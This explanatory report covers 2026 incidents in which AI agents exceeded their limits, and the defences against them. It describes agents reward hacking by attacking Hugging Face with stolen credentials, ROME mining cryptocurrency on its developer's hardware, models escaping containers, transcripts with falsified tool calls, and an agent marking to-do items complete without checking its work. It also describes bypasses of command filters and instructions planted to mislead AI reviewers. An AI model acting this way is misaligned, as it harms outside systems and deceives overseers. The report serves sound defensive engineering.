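The closest reported case to an AI system taking computing power is ROME, an agent model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. During training, it reportedly diverted hardware to mine cryptocurrency, a way to earn money by performing many calculations.

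*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, describes a training system made up of three programs. One runs the training and requests practice environments, another executes the model's actions in sandboxes, and the third manages the information that passes between the model and those environments. A model in such a system runs code constantly, and much of that code is new. If one of its sandboxes can reach valuable chips, the model can use them without stealing a key or getting a scheduler to allocate them.

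The paper also reports that ROME's developers traced the mining to the agent by comparing firewall alerts with its training records, which showed that the agent had started the tool calls involved. This doesn't establish what the agent was trying to achieve. The case is fairly strong evidence that a model in training can use its developer's hardware without authorisation, but weaker evidence that models seek computing power for its own sake.

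### What the agents were after

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to pass the test, but conclude that most of them were mainly looking for information about the automatic scorer.

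Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face to get around that check. OpenAI had not installed it, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

The investigators had AI agents label the motives in the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Each attacker could have several motives.

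| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

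Around 60% of the agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and roughly 30% because of solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. For the analysis they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was describing. At least 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool calls, although all those the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

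Even with these limits, the evidence counts against the idea that the agents sought power for its own sake. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AISI similarly concludes that its agents acted to complete their assigned task.

But two thirds of the sampled agents showed a wider interest in infrastructure or credentials. Agents often had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help, but hoped to find something useful for the group. The agent that first ran code there reasoned that old logs might help other agents, even if they didn't contain the answer to its own task. Access is useful for many tasks, so a system can gather it without valuing it for its own sake. The same could be true of computing power, since an agent would have a reason to take more if its task needed more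 than the developer had allotted.

The agents also knew that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. A third avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but went on using stolen credentials. In the transcripts they checked, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. In its own case, AISI cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

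The attacker's motive made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which revoked credentials, rebuilt machines and tightened the rules for starting jobs before it knew which model was responsible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedy is the same when an AI is involved, which is to isolate whatever executes code, limit privileges and use credentials that expire quickly. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's engineers noted that a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws. They thought the main difference was speed, because agents can test more routes and replace failed ones faster.

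Motive matters more to the developer, who has to predict when the behaviour will recur. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate how the motives behind the most serious ones arose, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's data suggest that impossible tasks are one cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

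Repairing the tests would therefore help, but it probably wouldn't be enough. AISI saw unsanctioned actions even in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Agents have also behaved this way outside hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files from Google Drive, which it could not reach, so it attacked the package server to get internet access. That attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded with the same type of attack.

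Both OpenAI and AISI stress that their tests lacked the safeguards of public products. OpenAI has since run preliminary experiments that added the instructions and harness from its public products, and the model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym less than a hundredth as often. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once. If the same reduction had applied evenly to the roughly 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent had found the first way into Hugging Face and shared it with the rest.

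## Limiting what unreviewed code can reach

Code that nobody has read needs limits that hold even when the model misbehaves. Whoever sets up the environment has to decide what separates the code from the host, the machine it runs on, and which network addresses, credentials and permissions the code may use. A mistake in either decision can undo the protection from the other. For example, code that holds a publishing key can do damage without escaping.

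### Checking the code before it runs

The easiest control to add is a filter that examines the code and rejects dangerous operations. The filter in PandasAI, whose flaw is recorded as CVE-2024-12366, failed repeatedly. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more 14 months later. Five days after the maintainers confirmed that their fixes stopped NVIDIA's first demonstration, NVIDIA produced a second.

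A filter checks only a program's text, so it can miss harm the program does when it runs. In one of NVIDIA's demonstrations, the code assembled a forbidden name while running, so the name never appeared in the text. The maintainers responded by adding a language model to judge whether code is safe, but NVIDIA expects attackers to bypass that too. The maintainers also released an extension that runs the code in a container, so code that gets past the filter no longer runs alongside the application's data and keys.

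Filters on shell commands have the same weakness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) summarises a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. The researchers used a language model to generate ways around the lists, then ran them in a sandbox to see which worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

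A language-level sandbox removes or replaces dangerous functions inside the interpreter, the program that executes the code. This gives stronger protection than inspecting the code's text, but the code usually still shares memory, files and keys with the application that called it, so a single overlooked function can give the code access to all of them.

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) measured how often an attacker can get harmful code past controls of this kind. It tested two code interpreters, which are agents that write code and immediately run it. OpenInterpreter connects the model directly to the command line. OpenCodeInterpreter scans the code for forbidden constructs and runs it in a sandbox. The 57,000 tests covered 25 risky scenarios, four kinds of attack and three ways of wording the request. The researchers checked the container for changes after each test, because an agent may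 say it refuses and run the code anyway.

| Interpreter | Model | Successful attacks, requests in plain language |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | CodeLlama-based, 13B | 52.6% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | CodeLlama-based, 7B | 51.4% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | DeepSeek-Coder-based, 6.7B | 49.3% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 60.0% |
| OpenInterpreter | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 63.2% |
| OpenInterpreter | GPT-4o | 69.3% |
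| OpenInterpreter | GPT-5-mini | 48.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo gives the fairest comparison because it ran on both. The extra controls lowered its overall attack success rate by only about three percentage points. With a forged conversation history, the rate fell from 87.1% to 66.9%, but attacks through manipulated tool output succeeded slightly more often. Across the six main models, a step-by-step description of harmful code succeeded in 62.5% of tests and the code itself in 48.4%. Ba and colleagues think this is because the model writes its own version of the described code, which the scanner doesn't recognise.

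These rates don't measure escapes, since a success means only that harmful code took effect inside a disposable container. Some scenarios are mild, such as listing the files in a folder. The newest model tested is GPT-5-mini, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. They still support planning for harmful code being run.

### Containers and small virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. A container gives a group of programs its own view of the disk and network, but all containers use the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape the container. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts its own kernel. Code that takes over this inner kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the virtual machine. In gVisor, a middle option,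 an ordinary program imitates a kernel and handles most requests itself.

| Method | What separates the code from the host | What a failure exposes | Cost in speed and convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Nothing, once the code has passed | Everything the application can reach | Very fast; rejects some harmless code |
| Language-level sandbox | Restrictions inside the interpreter | The application's memory, files and keys | Fast; some libraries stop working |
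| Container | The host's own kernel | The host and its other containers | Most software works; set-up can outweigh a very short run |
| gVisor | An imitation kernel | The host's kernel behind it | Some build tools slow down or fail |
| MicroVM | A separate kernel and the monitor | The host, if the monitor fails too | Each run needs a kernel and a disk image |

The overhead of isolating code matters less for longer jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that containers and microVMs can be out of proportion for a Python script that takes 50 milliseconds. For an agent that works for an hour, the start-up time hardly matters. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services run on microVMs, as do E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two hosted services for running agents' code.

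Two products of the same type can differ a great deal. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one Linux machine by running the same small jobs and counting the kinds of request that each product's isolating layer made to the host's kernel. The three microVM products made 5 to 25 kinds, gVisor 33 to 41, and the container product Daytona 57 to 62.

They also checked for 14 kernel features linked to past attacks. gVisor left five reachable and E2B's microVM seven, but the other two microVM products left 11 and 12, about as many as Daytona's 11. A buyer therefore can't judge a product by the word "microVM", although a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, so those two products may not be as weak as a container. Updates also matter, and one of the microVM products, Arrakis, had not updated its isolating software for more than 15 months.

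Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested whether models can escape from containers. They built 18 containers with known weaknesses, placed each inside a virtual machine, and told the model to read a file outside the container. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half their attempts, many of which cost around a dollar. Both models did best against common configuration mistakes, such as giving the container access to the program that manages all the containers on the host. Neither solved any task in the two hardest categories.

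Soon afterwards the researchers tested newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. It could use 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the first round, which may explain some of the improvement. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it with an exploit.

Since every container had a planted weakness, the results don't show that models can escape a patched, well-configured one. But the agents also found four routes out that the researchers had not planted, two of which used default login details left in the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues advise against relying on ordinary container isolation alone. A sensible default for unreviewed code is the setup they cite from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the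 bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

### Network, credentials and permissions

A virtual machine does not stop code from using whatever its owner has given it access to. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation with access control on a shared test. Existing measurements therefore don't show how much protection each adds, but the incidents of 2026 show that both are necessary.

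**Network destinations.** It is safest to block all outgoing connections and then allow the few that the task needs. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents whose sandboxes can reach only the training program and a package server that requires a login specific to the job. They can't reach the cloud provider's metadata addresses, from which a machine can obtain its own credentials. The agents at Hugging Face collected credentials from such an address.

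The system enforces these rules in the network, because a model can change any setting inside its own sandbox. At start-up, each sandbox tries to contact the metadata addresses, and the run stops if any of them responds. Limits must apply before any untrusted code runs. Rashidi describes a flaw in early versions of Claude Code that could let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project.

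Restricting a program to approved addresses doesn't stop it from sending secrets to them. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave coding agents tasks such as uploading a status report, and in some runs injected an instruction to include a secret. A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but only 6 of 8 ordinary tasks succeeded in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second. When a program outside the sandbox forwarded requests to approved addresses, the uploads worked again, but the agents could also leak secrets. Blocking any request that contained a complete line from the secret file kept the ordinary tasks working, but two attacks got around this by sending the secret without the rest of its line. The test was small and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, but the leaks through approved addresses follow from the design, since a rule that checks only addresses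 can't detect secrets in a request.

**Credentials.** An agent should hold few credentials, each short-lived and bound to one task. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential can be used. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents left stolen credentials in public repositories, according to a security company's analysis published by SC Media. One was a cloud credential issued at about 18:00 on 11 July. The agents posted it two or three hours later, and it stopped working at 00:13. A database credential in the same place had no expiry date, so it would work until somebody replaced it.

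If the cloud credential had lasted only an hour, it would have been useless by the time the agents posted it. Expiry would not have stopped the agent that first took it, because an agent can use a credential within seconds. A short lifetime mostly protects against later use by others, while the credential's scope determines what whoever takes it first can do.

**Permissions** determine which files the code can change and whether it runs as root, the administrator account. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how such limits affect coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions, then without root, and finally without root and with network access limited to a short list of addresses and a mostly read-only disk. Under the strictest rules, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across the 12 agents, and running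 costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks were impossible under those rules.

For two agents, the researchers also report results with only root access removed. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of tasks without restrictions, 56.6% without root and 53.9% under the full set of restrictions. Grok 4.5 went from 82.0% to 73.0% and then 74.9%, although its costs rose at each step. For these two agents, most of the lost success came from removing root, so the network limits may do less harm to performance than the combined results suggest. The agents also weren't told about the restrictions and discovered them only through errors. Telling them in advance might recover some of the lost success, but the study didn't test this.

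### One faulty script, two sets of credentials

Suppose an agent writes a script to count the rows in one folder of a project's cloud storage, and nobody reads the script before it runs. The script makes temporary copies of the files and deletes the copies at the end. The agent mistakenly leaves the temporary folder's name blank, so the delete command applies to all the storage the script can reach.

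In both cases below, the script runs in the same microVM and never escapes. In one, the developer has copied all her credentials into the microVM. In the other, it holds only one token, which can read that folder and expires after an hour.

| What the script could reach | With the developer's credentials | With the one-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| The folder it has to count | Read, change and delete | Read |
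| The project's other stored data | Read, change and delete | No access |
| The source code | Read and change | No access |
| The package registry | Publish a release under her name | No access |
| The computing account | Start new machines at her expense | No access |
| All of these after one hour | The same, until someone revokes the keys | No access |

The faulty command deletes the project's data if it runs with the developer's credentials, but if it runs with the token, the storage service rejects it, and the developer gets an error message and has to fix the script. The faulty command uses only the storage permission, but an injected instruction in the same script could use every permission in the table.

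Even with the token, the script can send any personal data in the folder to any address the network allows. The token's expiry also gives little protection if the script can request a new one, so the service that issues tokens should run outside the machine and check which task each request comes from.

### The package server that opened the internet

OpenAI's hacking tests followed some of this advice. The network rules allowed the ExploitGym agents only to install software through the package server, which ran Artifactory. The server fetched packages from public registries, so the agents never had to contact them directly. Some of OpenAI's other research jobs could also use a web cache.

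According to OpenAI, on 9 July 2026 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. The network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then reached the internet by exploiting the package server, which did have a connection.

The server could do much more than deliver packages. It also stored files, and because OpenAI had given many jobs the same login, agents could use it as a message board without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, agents combined this shared login with a flaw in the server to make themselves administrators. After the server failed under their activity on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new jobs and restricted the requests that agents could make. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different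 flaw.

Every permitted outlet from a sandbox is part of its boundary, so a server that connects to the internet on behalf of untrusted code needs at least the same isolation, updates and monitoring as the sandbox. Fixing only the flaw that agents have just used is not enough, because the server may have others. Willison notes that the release notes for one version of Artifactory list eight flaws whose discovery is credited to OpenAI.

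The test made the server an attractive target, because almost any server would have been easier to break into than ExploitGym's unsolved tasks were to solve. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment must be more secure than the program under test, or the agent may find the environment easier to break.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access about a month before the security alert of 27 June. If a server exists only to deliver packages, any other traffic through it is a reason to stop the run and investigate.

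On 20 July OpenAI began requiring microVMs for all jobs in this research environment and at first blocked all their outgoing connections. It later removed the package server from the environment. In the longer term, OpenAI plans to put two independent layers of network control around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. Some of that code may still use a cached internet service when a task requires it, so OpenAI will have to defend that service as part of the boundary.

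The package server in *Arctic-SWE* is the same kind of outlet. Its job-specific login avoids a shared credential but wouldn't protect against a flaw in the server's software. If developers know which packages a task needs, they can install them before the agent starts and do without the outlet.

### AISI's changes after July 2026

AISI had given its agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

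AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its simulated networks for hacking tests. Staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

The new controls have to leave enough access for a realistic test, and AISI hasn't said which destinations it will allow. An agent that needs to download tools may well need GitHub, where one of AISI's agents proposed its malicious code. A list of approved addresses can't allow downloads from GitHub while blocking proposals like that one, so AISI would also have to restrict what agents can do on the site, for example by letting them download files but not log in or post.

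## Reviewing code changes before they are merged

A sandbox confines code while an agent works on it. Once someone merges the change, the same code runs on the project's build servers and its users' machines, often without a sandbox. Reviewing the change before the merge gives a person the chance to reject it.

Many projects ask for one approval from someone other than the author. That is a weak requirement when agents write most of the code, because one agent can approve another's work, or keep editing after a person has approved. A rule that still holds has four parts:

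1. An agent may propose a change, but only a person may approve it. The programmer who gave the agent its task can approve an ordinary change if she has read it.
2. An approval covers one exact version and lapses if anyone edits the change afterwards.
3. Changes to build files, dependency lists and agent instructions need the approval of a named owner. A few lines in such a file can decide what the build servers run, or what a reviewing agent ignores.
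4. Changes to sensitive paths need two people, and at least one of them must have had no part in the change. Sensitive paths include login code, release workflows, the code that scores a model in training, and the file that sets these rules.

The platform that merges changes has to enforce the rule, because an agent can disregard an instruction. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026), a tool that checks agents' claims about code, has its restrictions built into the program for this reason. The platform also has to identify which accounts belong to people, which depends partly on signatures. The rule does not protect the test servers, which usually run a proposed change before anyone has approved it.

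### Whether reviewers have the time

Human review can work. A maintainer who read the malicious pull request from AISI's test rejected it. But review takes time, and agents have increased the amount of code to review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The paper's main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, about 1.46-fold, but reviewers have to deal with the whole increase. Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer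 had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers may have read the code they approve without comment, but they may have had little time to do so. Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a week and spends 30 minutes on each, which takes 50 hours. If agents raise the number to 209 and the team's hours stay the same, each change gets about 14 minutes. The changes may also be longer. At the company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. With the same growth, the team's review time would fall from about 51 seconds per line to 14.

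He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or declined a little. If agents had often broken the product in obvious ways, that share would probably have risen.

The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about security. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and a program with a security flaw usually works normally until an attacker or a researcher finds the flaw, which can take years. Developers may also patch a bad change instead of reverting it. Reverts per developer did rise, by a factor of about 1.4, but other pull requests rose faster, which kept the share of reverts down. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the company had changed the review that decides what gets merged.

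This company may not be typical, because it gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets, but records from public projects also show little human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that a person wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Both figures may overstate how many changes went unread, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a record.

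*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests with a formal review by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Across all contributors, AI-written changes had fewer reviews than other changes. This gap disappears after weighting the results by contributor, so the heaviest users of agents may account for most of the gap.

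### What agents check before they hand over

A reviewer with 14 minutes will probably rely on the agent to have tested its own work. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) measured how often a coding agent did so in 45 sessions between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human request to the next, and looked at the 893 in which the agent edited code. They counted an episode as verified if some check ran after the last edit. Running the changed script, compiling the code or opening the page in a browser was enough.

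An estimated 23.4% of these episodes ended without any such check (95% confidence interval: 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent also kept to-do lists, and it marked 186 of 322 items complete after editing code without checking the result. Only 4.5% of the checks it ran were formal tests.

All the sessions came from the first author's computer and used one product, GitHub Copilot in the editor VS Code. He also audited the program that classified the episodes, and its first version had put the unverified share at 42.1%. The program can't detect checks that the developer made by hand outside the session, so some of the "unverified" code may have been tested. But it also counts a failed test as verification, because it records only that a check ran. The figure is a good reason to ask for test results with every change, but we shouldn't expect the same rate elsewhere.

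### How often generated code has security flaws

Published flaw rates vary widely, mostly because researchers examined different kinds of code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) summarises several measurements. In an early test of GitHub Copilot, about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable, but the researchers had built the tasks around well-known dangerous weaknesses. In the more recent BaxBench benchmark, attackers could exploit roughly half of the generated web backends that otherwise worked.

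Surveys of real projects give lower figures. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files that their authors had attributed to AI tools. Of these, 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness, and Python files had the highest rates. The paper also cites tests in which 45% of AI-written samples failed. A detectable weakness isn't always exploitable, and a survey of finished files misses flaws that someone had already fixed.

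It is harder to say whether people write more secure code, because security benchmarks usually have no matching code by human programmers, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared the two using more than 500,000 samples and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI-written code, though the models they tested are now old.

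The case for review holds even if agents introduce as many flaws per change as people do, because 2.09 times as many changes would still introduce 2.09 times as many flaws.

### How many flaws reviewers catch

Two benchmarks from October 2026 test AI reviewers on real code changes that turned out to be faulty. Yang, He and colleagues built CRBugBench from 1,000 such changes in 98 public repositories (*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, 2026). A human reviewer caught the bug before the merge in half of the changes, and people found it only afterwards in the rest. An AI reviewer succeeds if one of its first five comments identifies the bug.

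*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on security. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine major projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The reviewer has to explain the cause of the flaw, not just point to the right line.

| Faulty changes | Reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---:|
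| CRBugBench: a person caught the bug before the merge | Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% |
| CRBugBench: people found the bug after the merge | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% |
| SecPRBench | Grok 4.6, the best of eight models | 78.1% |
| SecPRBench | MiniMax M3, the weakest | 32.5% |
| SecPRBench | All eight models together | 91.3% |

Neither benchmark measures how many flaws human reviewers catch. CRBugBench gives a human rate of 50% only because its designers took half of the bugs from human reviews. The more useful result is the model's 64.2% detection rate on bugs that had got past whatever review the projects did.

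The combined figure for people and Claude Opus 5, 82.1%, also follows from the design, because it adds the later bugs that the model found to the half that people had already caught. This assumes that people review just as well when they have the AI's comments. An earlier controlled experiment, which the CRBugBench paper cites, casts doubt on that. Expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save any time.

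### What AI reviewers add, and how they fail

AI can review code at a scale that people can't. In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars per change. The best score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. *The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes from such progress that agents should replace human inspection.

That paper concedes that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure human reviewer would speak up. Its main remedy is to require several independent agents, possibly built on different models, to agree before approval. In SecPRBench, the three leading models together found about nine in ten of the 265 vulnerabilities, but adding more models then helped little. All eight found only one more than the best four, and missed 23. If the models' errors had been independent, the eight would be expected to miss less than one.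 Some of those 23 flaws may be hard for any reviewer, so the result doesn't prove that the models share blind spots.

A model may also miss the same kinds of flaw when it reviews code as when it writes it. To address this, *The End of Code Review* recommends using models that specialise in security as reviewers. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a small test, instead had a model from another provider review an agent's solutions to 12 programming issues. The review changed no test result, but this is weak evidence because there were so few issues.

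*The End of Code Review* also concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in the change. Isbarov and colleagues showed that a planted instruction file can make a reviewing agent overlook a flaw. Even without an attack, reviewers in CRBugBench sometimes trusted a misleading description or comment. They seldom tested such claims, and Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten of its steps.

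AI reviewers also miss flaws by reporting a different problem in a file that contains the flaw, which accounted for 68% of the misses in SecPRBench. A programmer might fix the reported problem and still merge the real flaw. Similarly, *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a reviewer that only blocks or passes changes can correctly block one on the basis of a mistaken diagnosis. Neither benchmark measures false alarms, which also use up human time.

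Performance on public code may not carry over to private code. When Yang and colleagues ran CRBugBench's method on two large company repositories, scores fell by up to 25.5%. More of the bugs there required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines.

An AI reviewer should therefore be able to hold back a change but never approve one. An attacker who misleads the AI then still has to get the change past a person who reads the code.

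### Sorting changes by risk

A team can't read everything with equal care, so it has to decide where its hours go. Assay does this partly by calculation. It divides a project into modules, usually folders, and gives each a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk = ½ × min(1, commits in the last 90 days ÷ 20) + ½ × min(1, modules that import it ÷ 10)

For each new commit, or recorded change, Assay finds every module that depends on the edited code, then sets the level of review from the number of affected modules and the highest risk score among them. The lowest level requires only that the edited modules pass their tests. Successively higher levels add tests for everything affected, then a scan for leaked keys and a more critical review, and finally a person's approval. At every level, someone other than the author must accept the evidence, but below the top level this can be another agent, which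 is looser than the rule above.

In FastAPI, a Python library for building web services, a person would have to review edits to 8 of the 195 modules. In Axum, a similar library for Rust, a person would have to review edits to 24 of the 90. Since frequent changes raise a module's score, these modules probably account for a larger share of the edits than of the modules.

The score estimates how much an error in a file could break, not how useful the file would be to an attacker. A release script that changed twice in 90 days and that no other module imports scores 0.05, even though it may handle the key used to publish the product. People can use a score like this to raise the level of review, but they still need to list the sensitive paths by hand.

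In CRBugBench, AI reviewers found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed code, tests and settings. Teams can require agents to split such work into smaller pull requests, although the total amount to read stays the same.

In the earlier example, suppose that 20 of the 209 weekly changes touch sensitive paths. If two people each spend 30 minutes on every one of them, those reviews take 20 of the 50 hours and leave about nine and a half minutes for each of the other 189 changes. A team that finds this too short can hire reviewers or merge fewer changes. It can also exempt some kinds of change from human review, and He and colleagues advise deciding in advance which ones. An open exemption is better than an approval from someone who hasn't read the code, because it leaves an accurate record of which changes nobody reviewed.

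### Tying test results to the version tested

A test result can go out of date, like an approval. Suppose a shop's checkout code uses a separate prices module. The checkout tests pass on Monday, and on Tuesday an agent edits the prices module. The checkout files haven't changed, but Monday's result no longer shows that the checkout code works.

Assay deals with this by attaching each result to a combined digest of the tested module and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Tuesday's edit changes the combined digest for checkout, so its test result is no longer valid. A result for the help pages remains valid because they don't use prices.

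Tiwari and colleagues compared this combined digest with two simpler methods by simulating random edits to four modules at a time in five public projects. Attaching results to a digest of the whole repository meant repeating every test after any edit. Attaching them only to the tested module's own digest left between 23% and 68% of the outdated results looking valid. The combined digest avoided that error and required projects to renew between 7.9% of results, in FastAPI, and 81.9%, in the Gin library, where most modules depend on one another.

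Assay then refuses any merge that lacks current, accepted evidence. It decides by fixed rules, without using a model. In 12 scripted scenarios, it allowed the merges from the three honest authors and blocked those from the nine dishonest ones. One dishonest script broke the code, substituted a placeholder for the test that would have failed, and got a careless reviewer to accept the passing result. Assay still blocked the merge, because fewer tests had run than before and no person had approved the reduction.

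The people who designed the checks also wrote the scenarios, and no language model took part, so a capable agent may find ways around the checks. For example, Assay counts tests without evaluating their quality, so an agent could keep the count up with tests that check nothing. Assay also finds dependencies by reading import statements, so it misses those that a program creates only while running. An agent that could read Assay's signing key could forge the evidence, so the key has to stay outside the agent's environment.

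## Signing code changes and recording which agent made them

A rule that lets agents propose changes but not approve them works only if someone can verify who made each change. Git does not verify this by default, and whoever makes a commit can enter any author name, email address, date and message. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* (ramimac.me) demonstrates this with a plausible bug fix falsely attributed to the chief executive of Vercel, a software company. GitHub makes such forgeries more convincing by using the entered details to link commits to real users' profiles (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025).

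### The Miasma forgeries

In June 2026, the Miasma worm forged author names on commits on a large scale. This malware spreads by using stolen credentials to copy itself into every project those credentials can change. Florescu (2026) describes in *The Bot That Never Was* how it hit five of his public projects within 49 seconds on the night of 3 June. The commits added a program that steals credentials, and configuration files that make AI coding tools run it when someone opens the project. They falsely named github-actions, GitHub's automation account, as their author.

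His follow-up, *Miasma worm, Part 2* (2026), describes a second set of commits he had missed at first. These were on side branches, which are parallel versions of the code that often go unchanged for months. The commits carried his name, routine messages such as "Update deps", and false dates going back to November 2023. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* listed 808 of the worm's commits on 11 June. All but three had the real maintainer's name, and their dates ranged from 2013 to 2026.

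GitHub's logs, unlike the commits themselves, showed that somebody had made the changes through GitHub's programming interface, from a Microsoft Azure address, with a login token that Florescu had created on 17 January. He had wiped and rebuilt both his computers in mid-May, but that didn't cancel the token at GitHub. Nobody has proved how the thief got the token, but Florescu suspects it was stolen through a dependency compromised in the TanStack attack.

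### Checking a signed commit

A signed commit includes a digital signature. In the example that iter.ca prints, the commit contains a digest of the project's files, the names of the author (who wrote the change) and the committer (who recorded it), the dates and the message. The signature covers every line except itself. Verification then has five steps:

1. Digest: recompute the digest of the files and compare it with the one in the commit.
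2. Signature: use the public key to check that the signature fits the text of the commit.
3. Key: check that the project accepts this key, and that nobody had revoked it and it had not expired when it made the signature.
4. Identity: find out which person or agent the key belongs to, and compare that with the author and committer named in the commit.
5. Policy: decide whether that person or agent may make this change on this branch, and whether reviewers approved this exact version.

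Florescu's forged commits would have failed at the second step because they were unsigned. But his projects didn't require signatures, so GitHub accepted the commits without the "Verified" badge it gives to signed ones. He now requires signatures on protected branches.

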